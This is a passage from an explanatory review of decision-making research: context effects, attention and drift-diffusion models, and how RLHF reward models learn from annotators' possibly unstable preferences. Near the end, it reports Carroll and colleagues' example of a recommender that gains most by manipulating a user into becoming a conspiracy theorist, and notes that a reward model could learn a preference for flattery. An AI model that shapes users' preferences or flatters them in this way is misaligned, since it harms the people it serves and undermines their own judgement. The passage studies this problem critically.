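None of these experiments brought a particular memory to mind while people were choosing between foods they already knew well. Bakkour and colleagues suggest directing people's thoughts to a quality such as saltiness, or giving them new memories connected with it. For example, an experimenter could give people an unusually good packet of crisps, remind half of them of it a week later, and then have everyone choose between crisps and chocolate several times. Under fixed-value read-out, the reminder should not change how often people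 choose the crisps. Under construction from stable ingredients, those reminded should choose the crisps more often while the memory is fresh, then return to their usual rate. A preference for crisps that outlasted the memory would point to value revision, or to value estimation in which people keep what they have learned.

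## Changing the other options and where people look

Experimenters can test whether people read out fixed values by keeping two options the same and changing either a third option or where the person looks. Suppose someone slightly prefers crisps to chocolate. If each snack has its own fixed value, adding pretzels to the shelf may lead the person to choose the crisps and the chocolate less often, but it can't make them prefer the chocolate to the crisps. Looking at the chocolate for longer shouldn't raise its value either.

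Noise weakens the prediction a little. Suppose each time she chooses, she draws a noisy value for every snack and picks the one with the highest. Adding pretzels doesn't change her draws for the other two, so an existing snack's share of choices can fall but can't rise, a property economists call regularity. A third option might also make her more cautious, which would help whichever snack she already preferred. It wouldn't help either of two snacks she likes equally, so tests often start from a pair that people choose about equally often.

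### Three context effects

Suppose snack A scores 6 for taste and 4 for health, snack B scores 4 and 6, and people choose each half the time. Researchers have described three effects of adding another snack:

| Added snack | Taste | Health | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, worse than A on both | 5 | 3 | Attraction | A gains on B |
| E, more extreme than A | 8 | 2 | Compromise | A, now in the middle, gains on B |
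| S, almost the same as A | 6.1 | 3.9 | Similarity | A loses more choices than B |

The similarity effect is compatible with fixed values. Suppose people choose A and B equally often, and then S, which is nearly identical to A, is added. The same noise probably affects A and S, so when one looks better than B, the other usually does too, and they split the choices that A used to get. B would keep its 50%, and A and S would get about 25% each. People would then choose B twice as often as A, although no value has changed. The attraction and compromise effects are harder to reconcile with fixed values, especially when A's share rises above its original 50%.

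An accumulation model can produce the attraction effect if people compare options one attribute at a time, as in decision by sampling. Suppose a person repeatedly picks two snacks and one attribute at random, and gives a point to the snack that scores higher on it. She chooses the first snack to reach three points. With only A and B available, each wins half the comparisons and is chosen half the time.

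Adding D makes six comparisons possible. A beats B on taste and D on both attributes, so it wins three. B beats A and D on health, and D beats B on taste. A therefore earns a point half the time, B a third of the time and D a sixth of the time. In a race to three points, she chooses A 64% of the time, B 29% and D 7%. A's share has risen from 50% to 64% although the taste and health scores haven't changed, so her preference is constructed from stable scores.

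The same rule doesn't produce the compromise effect, because A, B and E would each win two of the six comparisons. The rule does produce it if people compare neighbouring snacks twice as often as distant ones, because A then wins 40% of the comparisons and B and E win 30% each. Decision field theory can produce all three effects through a different mechanism, in which similar options suppress one another more strongly than dissimilar ones.

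### How large the effects are

Two well-known examples come from surveys that Simonson and Tversky published in 1992. When people could have $6 or an elegant pen, 36% took the pen. When they were also offered a less attractive pen, hardly anyone took that one, but 46% took the elegant pen. In the other example, people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one. When an expensive camera was added, 22% chose the cheap one and 57% chose the mid-priced one.

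With about a hundred people in each group, neither rise in share is large enough to be conclusive on its own. The balance between the two original cameras changed much more, with the mid-priced one going from 50% to 72% of the choices that went to either. If values were fixed and noise was shared, the balance should have shifted away from the mid-priced camera, because an expensive camera should compete mostly with it. But people may also have learned something from the expensive camera, such as that the mid-priced one was not a luxury, and value estimation allows for such learning.

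The attraction effect is also less general than these examples suggest. Frederick, Lee and Baskin argued in 2014 that it largely depends on describing every attribute with a number, and that it usually disappears when people taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room. In a 2018 study of choices between rectangles, Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling found that the inferior option instead made the similar one less popular. *The Synthesis of Preference* adds that most studies don't check whether context effects last or survive repeated choices, and that some consumers seek extreme options instead of avoiding them.

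If the attraction effect depends on describing the options with numbers, it is weak evidence about how people choose between snacks they know by taste, though better evidence about how they choose from a table of specifications.

### Comparing numbers that have a right answer

People's judgements can depend on comparisons even when taste plays no part. In *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, Mezzadri and Woodford (2026) showed 112 people two sequences of seven numbers, one pair of numbers at a time. Participants then had to pick the sequence with the higher average to keep, or the one with the lower average to discard, and earned money for correct choices. The researchers used the same numbers in three conditions and changed only which numbers appeared together.

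People were right 74% of the time when the paired numbers were close in size, but only 52–53% of the time when they were further apart, which is barely better than guessing. The analysis left out six people who had done badly on easy trials.

A shorter example shows how this could happen. The left sequence is 20, 50 and 80, and the right one is 24, 53 and 79, so the right has the higher total by 6. If the pairs are 20 and 24, 50 and 53, and 80 and 79, the right side is higher in two of the three. If they are 20 and 79, 50 and 24, and 80 and 53, the right side is higher by 59 in one pair and lower by 26 and 27 in the others. Someone who picks the side that is higher in more pairs will choose correctly with the first pairing and wrongly with the second.

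About half the participants gave large differences too little weight, and some came close to counting wins. Many of the others gave large differences slightly too much weight. In the best model for most people, comparisons were also noisier when the two numbers were further apart.

These results rule out the idea that people work out each total separately and then compare the totals. Critics of similar experiments have suggested that pooling data from people who are each consistent can make them look irrational. *Reply to Davis-Stober et al* (Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, 2016) disputed this. Pooling can't explain these results, because accuracy could not differ between the conditions unless at least some individuals did worse in one of them.

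However, each sequence had a fixed total that did not depend on the other sequence, so people's choices depended on context even though the options had settled values. A context effect can therefore show that people compare attributes directly, but it does not show that they lack a settled preference. Showing the numbers side by side for under a second also encouraged direct comparison, which people may do less when choosing between familiar foods.

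### Simonson's reply

This result fits Simonson's 2008 objection that many demonstrations of constructed preferences reflect difficulty in judging absolute values. For example, a traveller may be sure that she prefers a quieter hotel room but not know how much extra to pay for it. If she decides by comparing it with the other rooms on offer, her choice will depend on what those rooms are, even though her preference for quiet is stable.

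*The Synthesis of Preference* largely agrees, and points out that context effects themselves depend on stable preferences. An inferior snack can't make A look better unless the person already prefers more taste and health to less. The commentary describes a way to combine stable and constructed preferences, which Tversky and Simonson proposed in 1993:

value in this set = settled value + *θ* × effect of the other options

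When the weight *θ* is zero, only the settled values matter. If B's settled value is 0.3 higher than A's, and the other options favour A by 1 point, A comes out ahead once *θ* exceeds 0.3.

The commentary also defends research on construction, arguing that construction plays a major part in real decisions. It suggests that the stable part of a preference may be a liking for broad qualities, such as fast computing, and that people work out what this means for a particular feature, such as processor speed, when they choose. It concedes that it is currently difficult to test whether a given choice came from an inherent or a constructed preference.

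Simonson's reply is a good objection to the claim that people make up preferences from nothing. It gives less support to the claim that overall values are fixed, because people could use a stable liking for speed or quiet to construct a new overall value each time.

### Values scaled by the values around them

Divisive normalisation is a half-way case between fixed and constructed values. Each option has its own value, which could be stored, but the brain divides it by a total that includes the values of the other options. The inputs are therefore fixed, but the outputs depend on context. Summerfield and Dumbalska, in *How does value distract?*, give a simple version for three options:

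signal for A = *v*_A / (*v*_A + *v*_B + *v*_C)

Here *v* is an option's value, not a drift rate. Suppose A is worth 6 and B is worth 4. With no third option, their signals are 0.60 and 0.40, a difference of 0.20. Adding an option worth 3 lowers the signals to 0.46 and 0.31, a difference of 0.15. If each signal has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance that A's signal is higher than B's falls from 92% to 86%.

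This version makes choices noisier but can't reverse a preference, because A still has the stronger signal on average. It doesn't explain the attraction effect. Landry and Webb (2017), in *Pairwise Normalization*, developed a version that compares options in pairs and scales each attribute separately in each comparison. Their version can produce both the attraction and compromise effects.

Recordings of neurons give some support to the idea that the brain scales an option's value by the alternatives. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, found that neurons in the monkey lateral intraparietal cortex respond to an option's value relative to the alternatives. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex that respond to an option's value regardless of what else is on offer, since one region could supply unscaled values and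 another could scale them.

In 2013, Louie, Khaw and Glimcher reported the predicted effect on behaviour. People and monkeys chose among three rewards, and as the worst reward became more valuable, they got worse at choosing the better of the other two. Researchers call the worst option the distractor and measure accuracy using only trials on which the person chose one of the other two.

Excluding choices of the distractor, the worst option, is important. Lee (2025), in *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets*, found that people chose their highest-rated snack 61% of the time when the worst of three was close to the second-best, and 74% when the gap was larger. This difference would also arise if values were fixed, because people sometimes chose the worst snack and would do so more often when it was nearly as good as the others.

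### A failed replication

In *Value-based attention but not divisive normalization influences decisions with multiple alternatives*, Gluth, Kern and colleagues (2020) repeated the human experiment with 102 people and ran an eye-tracking experiment with 37. They preregistered both. In the direct replication, raising the distractor's value by one standard deviation changed the log-odds of picking the better of the other two snacks by −0.01 on average. Raising the better snack's own value by the same amount changed them by 1.11. In the eye-tracking experiment, the data were 158 times as likely if the distractor had no effect as under the alternative the researchers tested.

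They also found a flaw in the original study's measure of the distractor's value, which divided that value by the average value of the other two options. Suppose the distractor is worth $1. If the ratio is 0.8, the other two options average $1.25. Both are worth more than the distractor, so they must differ by less than 50 cents. If the ratio is 0.4, they average $2.50 and could differ by almost $3. A high ratio therefore tends to go with a harder choice, which people get wrong more often whatever effect the distractor has.

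In simulations without any normalisation, comparing high and low ratios produced a false positive 27% of the time. Using the distractor's own value instead lowered the rate to about 2%. But a regression that included the values of the other two options gave few false positives with either measure, so the flaw doesn't invalidate every analysis that used the ratio. Webb, Glimcher and Louie disputed Gluth's conclusion in a reply published the same year.

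Gluth and colleagues favour an attention-based explanation. In their data, people took longer to choose when the distractor was more valuable. They looked at good and bad distractors about equally at first, but stopped looking at the bad ones sooner. An accumulation model in which valuable items attract gaze, and gaze adds to the evidence for them, could reproduce these patterns. Summerfield and Dumbalska call the replication failure convincing, but note that attention doesn't easily explain the monkey data, because the monkeys responded about ten times as fast as the people and were even more affected by the distractor.

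Other experiments have found the opposite effect, where a better distractor improves choices between the other two options. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* reports that both effects coexist in data from three sites, and *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* reports little consensus on whether distractors help or harm. There is therefore only weak evidence that a distractor's value makes people choose less accurately between snacks.

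### When people favour what they look at

People tend to choose the option they look at longer. Zylberberg and colleagues note that people's gaze shifts towards the option they eventually choose as the decision nears its end, and that people often choose whatever they looked at last.

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel proposed the attentional drift-diffusion model in 2010 to explain such patterns. It is an ordinary DDM, except that it discounts the value of the item the person isn't looking at:

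looking left: *v* = *k*(*u*_left − *θ* *u*_right)

looking right: *v* = *k*(*θ* *u*_left − *u*_right)

Here *v* is again the drift rate, and *θ* is now the share of its value that the unattended item keeps, between 0 and 1. Suppose crisps are on the left and worth 5, chocolate is on the right and worth 6, *k* is 1 and *θ* is 0.7. Evidence moves towards the crisps at 5 − 0.7 × 6 = 0.8 while she looks at them, and towards the chocolate at 6 − 0.7 × 5 = 2.5 while she looks at it. If she divides her time equally, the average drift is 0.85 towards the chocolate. If she spends 80% of the time on the crisps, the average drift is 0.14 towards the crisps.

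Where a person looks can reverse their choice between two options even if the stored values of both stay fixed. An effect of gaze is therefore evidence against a simple read-out, in which attention makes no difference, but not against stored values.

Gaze must also affect choice, not just reflect what the person already intends to choose. Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value*, compare looking with reaching. People who choose by hand reach for the item they want just before they take it, but nobody concludes that reaching made them want it. However, *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* reports that people tend to look first at valuable options, even after allowing for what they eventually choose, so intention alone doesn't explain that first look.

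### Steering attention

Experimenters have tried to establish whether attention affects choice by showing one option for longer, asking for a choice while the person is looking at a particular option, or drawing attention with a visual cue. The second method is the least convincing, because it changes when people answer but not necessarily what they look at. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (2022) describes the experimental evidence that attention affects choice as "mixed and highly contended".

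Pleskac and colleagues had 61 people watch two circles of flickering dots, described to them as fish surfacing in two ponds. Half chose a pond to fish in and earned points for the number of fish that would appear at the next instant. The others judged which pond had more fish on average. Before each trial, a red dot flashed as a cue for about a fifteenth of a second, either in the centre or on one side, and participants knew to ignore it.

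The cue influenced people's choices of where to fish more than their judgements of number. In a second study, which controlled how long people saw each option, attention again had a larger effect on preferences than on judgements of number. Since the dots were the same in both tasks, this is good evidence that attention does more than make an option easier to see. The studies don't test stored liking, because each pond's value was shown on the screen. The two tasks also paid people differently, and only the fishing task involved a gamble.

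Losses provide a sharper test of the attentional DDM. If two lotteries are each worth −5 and *θ* is 0.7, looking at the left one gives −5 + 3.5 = −1.5, so evidence moves away from it. Looking longer at a bad option should therefore make people less likely to choose it. *Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices* (Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel, 2026) tested this in experiments with 72 and 50 people. Participants still favoured the lottery they looked at longer, by about as much for losses as for gains.

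Eum and colleagues suggest that people value each lottery relative to the worst one available. If the worst is worth −10, a lottery worth −5 is 5 points better, so looking at it makes people more likely to choose it, as with a gain. People also chose between losses faster when the total value of the two lotteries was higher. This counts against a constant-bonus model, in which looking adds the same amount of evidence whatever the option's value, because that model predicts no link between response times and total value. The evidence for a relative scale is fairly good, though in the experiment that used dots to show the odds, many participants' choices fitted the constant-bonus model or a mixture of the two.

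This seems to conflict with Frömer and colleagues' finding that seeing poor items for longer made people less likely to choose them. Their participants saw the two items alternately, whereas Eum's could look freely at both. Eum and colleagues note that showing options one at a time encourages people to judge each separately, which makes such reversals more likely. If so, the direction of the gaze effect depends partly on how people make the comparison.

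Attention may also affect evidence that people have already gathered. In Shevlin, Gwinn and colleagues (2026), *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, 20 people sampled snacks from two lotteries until they were ready to choose one. They favoured the lottery they had looked at longer, even when the analysis left out the final sample, by which point they were most likely to have decided. Activity in a frontal region that helps prepare actions followed the accumulated value weighted by gaze. The experimenters measured gaze but didn't control it, so early intentions to choose one lottery could still explain part of the result.

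### The order in which people see the options

Shoppers usually see options one after another, and may start comparing them before seeing them all. Hu, Domenech and Pessiglione (2020), in *Order matters*, proposed that people compare each new option with the best so far, then raise the winner's value and lower the loser's. Under this proposal, people revise values without making any visible choice. The best of four options can win three comparisons if it comes first, but only one if it comes last.

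Ninety-two people rated items such as foods, films and music, then saw three to six of them one by one and picked a favourite. In one experiment, each item stayed hidden after it was shown. The chance of choosing the highest-rated item fell by about 1.5 percentage points for each place later it appeared in the sequence. In another, people could reveal items again but did so on only 12% of trials, and the chance fell by about 2 points per place. When the researchers showed all the options again before the choice, the chance fell by only 0.4 points per place, which was not statistically significant.

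A tendency to remember the first item doesn't explain the results as well as the best-fitting model, in which the first item gets a bonus and so does the winner of each later comparison. In the experiment where items stayed hidden, each bonus was worth about 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, so the best of four items would gain less than 2 points by coming first instead of last.

The evidence that this effect depends on hiding the options is weaker than it looks, because the fall in the third experiment is not significantly smaller than the fall in either of the others, judging by the reported standard errors.

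Order can also affect choices without changing values. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* reports that monkeys offered two juices in sequence favoured the second, and that the bias appeared in neural activity while they compared the juices, not while they valued them. Hu and colleagues inferred their bonuses from choices alone, so a similar bias in comparison might explain some of what their model treats as a change in value. Asking people to rate the items partway through the sequence could help separate these explanations, although rating might itself prompt the comparisons.

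## What a preference learner can recover from human choices

A preference learner is a statistical or machine-learning method that infers what people value from what they choose. One example is the reward model used to train chatbots in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two answers from a language model and pick the better one. Developers train the reward model to give each answer a score that fits these choices, then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. How much the reward model can learn depends partly on whether the annotators have settled values to report.

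### The rule behind reward models

Most reward models use a rule that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the rewards, or scores, of the two answers. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which it does by lowering an average penalty. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule assigns to the annotator's choice. If A's reward is 1 point higher than B's, the rule gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, so the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if she picks B.

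The Bradley–Terry rule is a special case of the drift-diffusion model (DDM). In a DDM with drift rate *v* and bounds at ±*a*, the probability of choosing the upper option is 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*)). This is the Bradley–Terry rule with a reward difference of 2*av*, which equals *v* when the bounds are at ±1/2. A reward model that fits well is therefore no better evidence of stored values than a DDM that fits well.

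### What response times add

Developers can learn more from each comparison if they record how long it took. Score a choice as +1 if the person picks the upper option and −1 if she picks the lower one. The average signed choice is then tanh(*av*), which also appears in the formula for mean decision time, (*a* / *v*) × tanh(*av*). Dividing the first by the second gives

average signed choice / average decision time = *v* / *a*

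The two people from the earlier table both pick the upper option 88% of the time, but one takes 0.76 seconds on average and the other takes 3.05. Their average signed choice is 0.76, and dividing it by their mean response times gives ratios of 1 and 0.25. Their choices alone give *av* = 1 for both. Multiplying this by the ratio gives *v*², so the quick person has a drift rate of 1 and a bound of 1, and the slow one has a drift rate of 0.5 and a bound of 2.

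Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, built a general method on this ratio. They proved that it still equals *v*/*a* when the starting point varies randomly around zero. It no longer equals *v*/*a* when the bounds fall over time, as Zylberberg and colleagues needed them to in order to fit the snack data. Hard choices take longer and end at lower bounds, so the ratio would exaggerate small differences in value compared with large ones. The learner also has to subtract non-decision time from each response.

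### Four recent methods

The 2025 framework fits a separate DDM to each person. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes less about timing and uses only the order of response times, usually within one annotator's work. If an annotator chose quickly between one pair of answers and slowly between another, the method trains the reward model to give the first pair a larger difference in reward. In simulations, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training using 61–83% as much data.

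Pooling annotators who disagree can also hide which option the average drift rate favours. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer answer A with a drift rate of 0.5, the other 25% prefer B with a drift rate of 3, and everyone has a bound of 1. Annotators then choose A 55% of the time, although the average drift rate is 0.375 towards B. The simple ratio can't correct this, because it always favours whichever option is chosen more often.

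Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* by weighting each signed choice according to its decision time. At a bound of 1, a choice made in 0.3 seconds gets a weight of 2.33, one made in 1 second gets 0.16, and one made in 2 seconds gets less than 0.01. The weighted average equals the average drift rate for any mix of annotators with the same bound.

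*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) aims to predict the choices of people who aren't in the training data. Sun, Xu and Wei train a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on choices from many people. The transformer then infers a new person's rewards from a handful of her choices and response times, without further training.

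| Method | Real data | Gain | What it assumes is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echenique and colleagues, 2025 | 100 people choosing between a sum now and $10 later | Errors on later choices fell from 7.5% to 6.3% | Each person's weights on money and delay |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Language-model answers compared by 227 annotators | None from response times; 3 percentage points on a standard test from using agreement between annotators | A utility function behind the choices |
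| Echenique and colleagues, 2026 | 13,793 choices from the same money-and-delay experiment, treated as anonymous | Similarity to the average participant's weights rose from about 0.994 to 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match | Each person's weights, and one bound for everybody |
| Sun and colleagues | 42 people choosing between gambles on foods | Accuracy for new people rose from 63.1% to 70.5%, given 16 of their choices | The rewards of each type of person |

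The gains from real response times all come from choices about money or food. The one test on language-model answers failed, perhaps because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference and justify it, so the recorded time covered more than the choice. Agreement between annotators was more useful in that test, but it measures how widely people share a preference, which may differ from how strongly each person holds it.

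The DDM also fit the timing data imperfectly. In the 2025 study, 95% of response times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, whereas a standard DDM puts only about 80% in that range when the choice is close. Real times therefore varied less than the model predicted.

The weights in the 2026 method depend heavily on the fastest responses, so small timing errors matter. If a learner failed to subtract 0.3 seconds of non-decision time, a choice that really took 0.3 seconds would get a weight of 0.69 instead of 2.33. Echenique and colleagues provide a correction, but it works only if non-decision time is the same for everyone. Averaging drift rates across people also assumes that a drift rate of 1 reflects the same strength of liking in everyone. One person's drift rate could be higher only because her samples are clearer.

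Sun and colleagues claim that no learner of the kind they study can adapt correctly to new people from choices alone. But their proof covers only a simplified one-layer network, which turns a person's choices into rewards by a fixed linear rule. If the Bradley–Terry rule holds, ordinary logistic regression can recover differences in reward from enough varied choices. Their results with food suggest that response times still help when choices are few.

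### One person in two states

All four methods would give misleading results for someone whose values depend on what she has in mind. In the earlier example, Anna's drift rate towards snack A was 0.8 when she gave taste a weight of 0.6, and −0.1 when a leaflet on heart disease had lowered that weight to 0.3. Suppose she makes half her choices with each weight, always with a bound of 1. Her average drift rate is then 0.35.

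She chooses A 83% of the time in one state and 45% in the other, or 64% overall. A learner that knows her bound and uses only her choices will estimate a drift rate of 0.29. The time ratio, which is her average signed choice (0.28) divided by her average decision time (0.91 seconds), gives 0.31. The weights in the 2026 method would recover 0.35, because the mathematics is the same for one person in two states as for two people who disagree.

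A learner can't tell from any of these numbers that there are two states. Even the correct average of 0.35 implies a taste weight of 0.45, which Anna never uses. A recommender that relied on this average would always offer her A, although she slightly prefers B half the time.

Anna's response times provide weak evidence of the two states. In a DDM with a constant drift rate and bound, decisions take equally long on average whichever option the person chooses. Anna, by contrast, would take an average of 0.89 seconds to choose A and 0.96 seconds to choose B. An experimenter would need about 4,000 choices between the same two snacks for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and falling bounds could also produce it.

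Repeating the choice is a better test if each state lasts for a while. Anna would match her earlier answer about 61% of the time when the two choices were close together in time, and 54% when they were far apart. About 700 repeats at each interval would give the same 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What the learner recovers under each hypothesis

If people read out fixed values, a learner can recover the differences between those values, up to a scale factor. More choices make the estimate more accurate, but the same craving or mood may affect all the choices a person makes in one sitting. Fifty choices on each of two days could therefore be more informative than a hundred on one day.

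Under value estimation, the learner recovers the person's current estimate, which lies between the true value and what she expected beforehand. A learner trained on her choices would underrate good options she had thought about only briefly. Adding annotators with the same expectations would not correct this, but giving each one more time might.

If people construct values from stable components, the learner recovers an average of those values across the situations in which developers collected the data, and that average may be wrong in other situations. For example, annotators paid to compare medical advice may give more weight to clarity than a frightened patient would. The learner would do better to estimate how people rate each attribute and how the weight they give it changes with the situation, which requires developers to vary the situation deliberately.

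Value revision is the hardest case for a learner, because the questions it asks change the person's later answers. Suppose a person likes two snacks equally, and each choice adds 0.1 to the value of the chosen snack and subtracts 0.1 from the other's. With a bound of 1 and a drift rate equal to the difference in value, she is equally likely to choose either snack first. The probability that she chooses the same snack again is 60% after she has chosen it once, 69% after twice, and 77% after three times. Someone who chose the other snack first tends to develop the opposite preference.

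Learners designed to use few questions often ask about pairs that seem close in value, so they could create some of the preferences they record. This is an extreme form of value revision, though. Alós-Ferrer and Granic found no such effect after easy choices between lotteries with real money at stake.

### Checking a dataset

Existing RLHF datasets contain many inconsistent ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets that contain repeated or similar items. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, one annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests were. The same person's ratings of two requests with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases.

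The inconsistency may not average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Part of this pattern could come from the scale, however, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. They also say it is unknown whether filtering annotators this way produces better reward models.

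One analysis sorted 44 conflicting PRISM ratings by their apparent cause and attributed 57% to annotators having no real opinion. It included only ratings that differed by at least 15 points, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole dataset. The sorting also relied on the content of each exchange, so a careless click on a greeting would look much the same as having no opinion about it.

Developers who are still collecting data can test for the cause more directly:

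1. Repeat some pairs after a few trials, after a hundred trials and in another session. If agreement falls with distance, then values, attribute weights or noise persist for a while and then change. If agreement is equally low at every distance, fresh noise is the likelier explanation. That noise limits every learner. When people repeat only 76% of their choices, as in the second gambling experiment by Spicer and colleagues, and their values are fixed, no learner can predict more than 86% of them.

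2. Randomise the order of the pairs and the side on which each option appears, and record both. If people who faced different earlier questions then answer a later one differently, by more than chance allows, the earlier questions caused the difference. That would point to value revision, to estimates that people carry forward, or to questions that leave an attribute in mind. Drift that happens regardless of the questions would not produce it. An option that wins more often on the left indicates a response bias. With the order on record, analysts can also run the trials forwards and backwards, as Zylberberg and colleagues did with Reval.

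3. Show the same pair with different accompanying options, and reword some items without changing their meaning. If a third answer reverses the preference between the other two, people's choices depend on comparisons within the set, and the learner needs the whole set to predict them. They may still have settled preferences that they find hard to apply. If rewording reverses the preference, the learner may be picking up a response to the wording and not to the content.

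4. Keep a later session out of training, and also keep out some random choices from the first session. If the learner predicts both badly, the choices are noisy or it is using the wrong features. If it predicts only the later session badly, fit it again to that session. A change in the bound alone would mean that people had become more or less careful. A change in the attribute weights would suggest that their priorities had moved.

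Each repeat uses money that could pay for a new comparison, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest starting with a small set of repeated items. Repeated items can't reveal every problem. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they may be judging different things even though each is perfectly consistent.

### Model the noise or change the target

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people want, respond to unstable preferences in two ways. One is to keep trying to learn an underlying reward but model the noise in people's choices better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind the method, describes models in which annotators share an underlying reward but differ in how reliably they follow it. In DDM terms, a more reliable annotator could have a higher bound. Other models in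 the review give each person or group its own reward.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this view. They think it is reasonable to treat an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts as weakly preferring A. But they object that noise models treat annotators who have no opinion, or who respond to the wording, the same way. Developers should exclude or downweight answers with no opinion behind them, and rewrite questions whose wording drives the answers. This is a good argument for finding out why answers vary before choosing a noise model, but a noise model could include wording and order as separate effects.

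*Aligning to Illusions* argues that averaging can't correct preferences shaped by how people are asked. In it, Wenbin Wu trained reward models on data in which he had reversed some of the annotators' choices. Reversing 10% at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. To halve the average gap in reward between chosen and rejected answers, he had to reverse about 16% of the choices for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Reversing the 30% of choices with the smallest gaps did much more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest.

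If unstable preferences mostly affect close comparisons, an overall error rate understates the harm. But Wu decided which choices to reverse, so his experiment doesn't show how many labels in ordinary datasets are wrong. Neither does his choice-blindness study. Participants failed to report 91% of the swaps, but the swaps came after they had chosen, and ordinary annotation involves no swaps.

The other conclusion is that preferences are the wrong target. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) criticise a "preferentist" approach, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that matching AI systems to preference data is a sound way to make those systems safe. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes their view that an annotator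 who picks an answer is judging whether it meets the standards for a particular kind of task, rather than reporting what she or the eventual user wants. They propose that the people affected by an AI system should negotiate the standards it follows.

This objection doesn't depend on how evidence accumulation works. An annotator could have a stable preference for flattering answers, and a reward model could recover it exactly, but flattery would still be a poor standard for medical advice.

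*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that preferences are the wrong target but rejects this remedy. It argues that even coherent preferences often harm society, and that people with harmful values could write those values into any standards they negotiate. It proposes that developers set a minimum standard that no negotiation can override. Somebody still has to choose that minimum, and choice data can't determine what it should be.

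The meaning of an inconsistent answer also depends on why developers consult annotators. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence about some fact, and having authority to decide on behalf of the public. If annotators extend the designers' judgement, a changed answer is probably a mistake to correct, but if they have authority, it may be a change of mind that developers should respect.

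Preferences that change over months raise a different problem, even if people read out fixed values within each session. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Better noise models can't determine which request the assistant should follow.

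The assistant can also influence what she wants. In another of their examples, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first showing is worth −100 by his present standards, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later showing at +100. If the system maximises his total satisfaction over more than two steps, judging each step by his preferences at the time, its best policy is to convert him. Optimising for his initial preferences avoids this, but it would also keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one.

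Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each either let the system influence people in ways that seem undesirable or made it so cautious that it would often do nothing. The researchers suspect that no single definition of the best behaviour exists, but they are hopeful because people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further by proposing that developers measure how a system changes its users' preferences and keep that influence within limits. They want any changes to be ones that people endorse on reflection and that don't come from manipulation. Part of their case rests on studies in which choosing an option changes how much people like it. That evidence is more limited than they suggest, since the corrected effects on ratings are modest and the large lottery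 experiment found no effect. Their examples of recommender systems and AI companions don't depend on those studies, because such systems could change what people want through months of exposure even if a single choice changes nothing.
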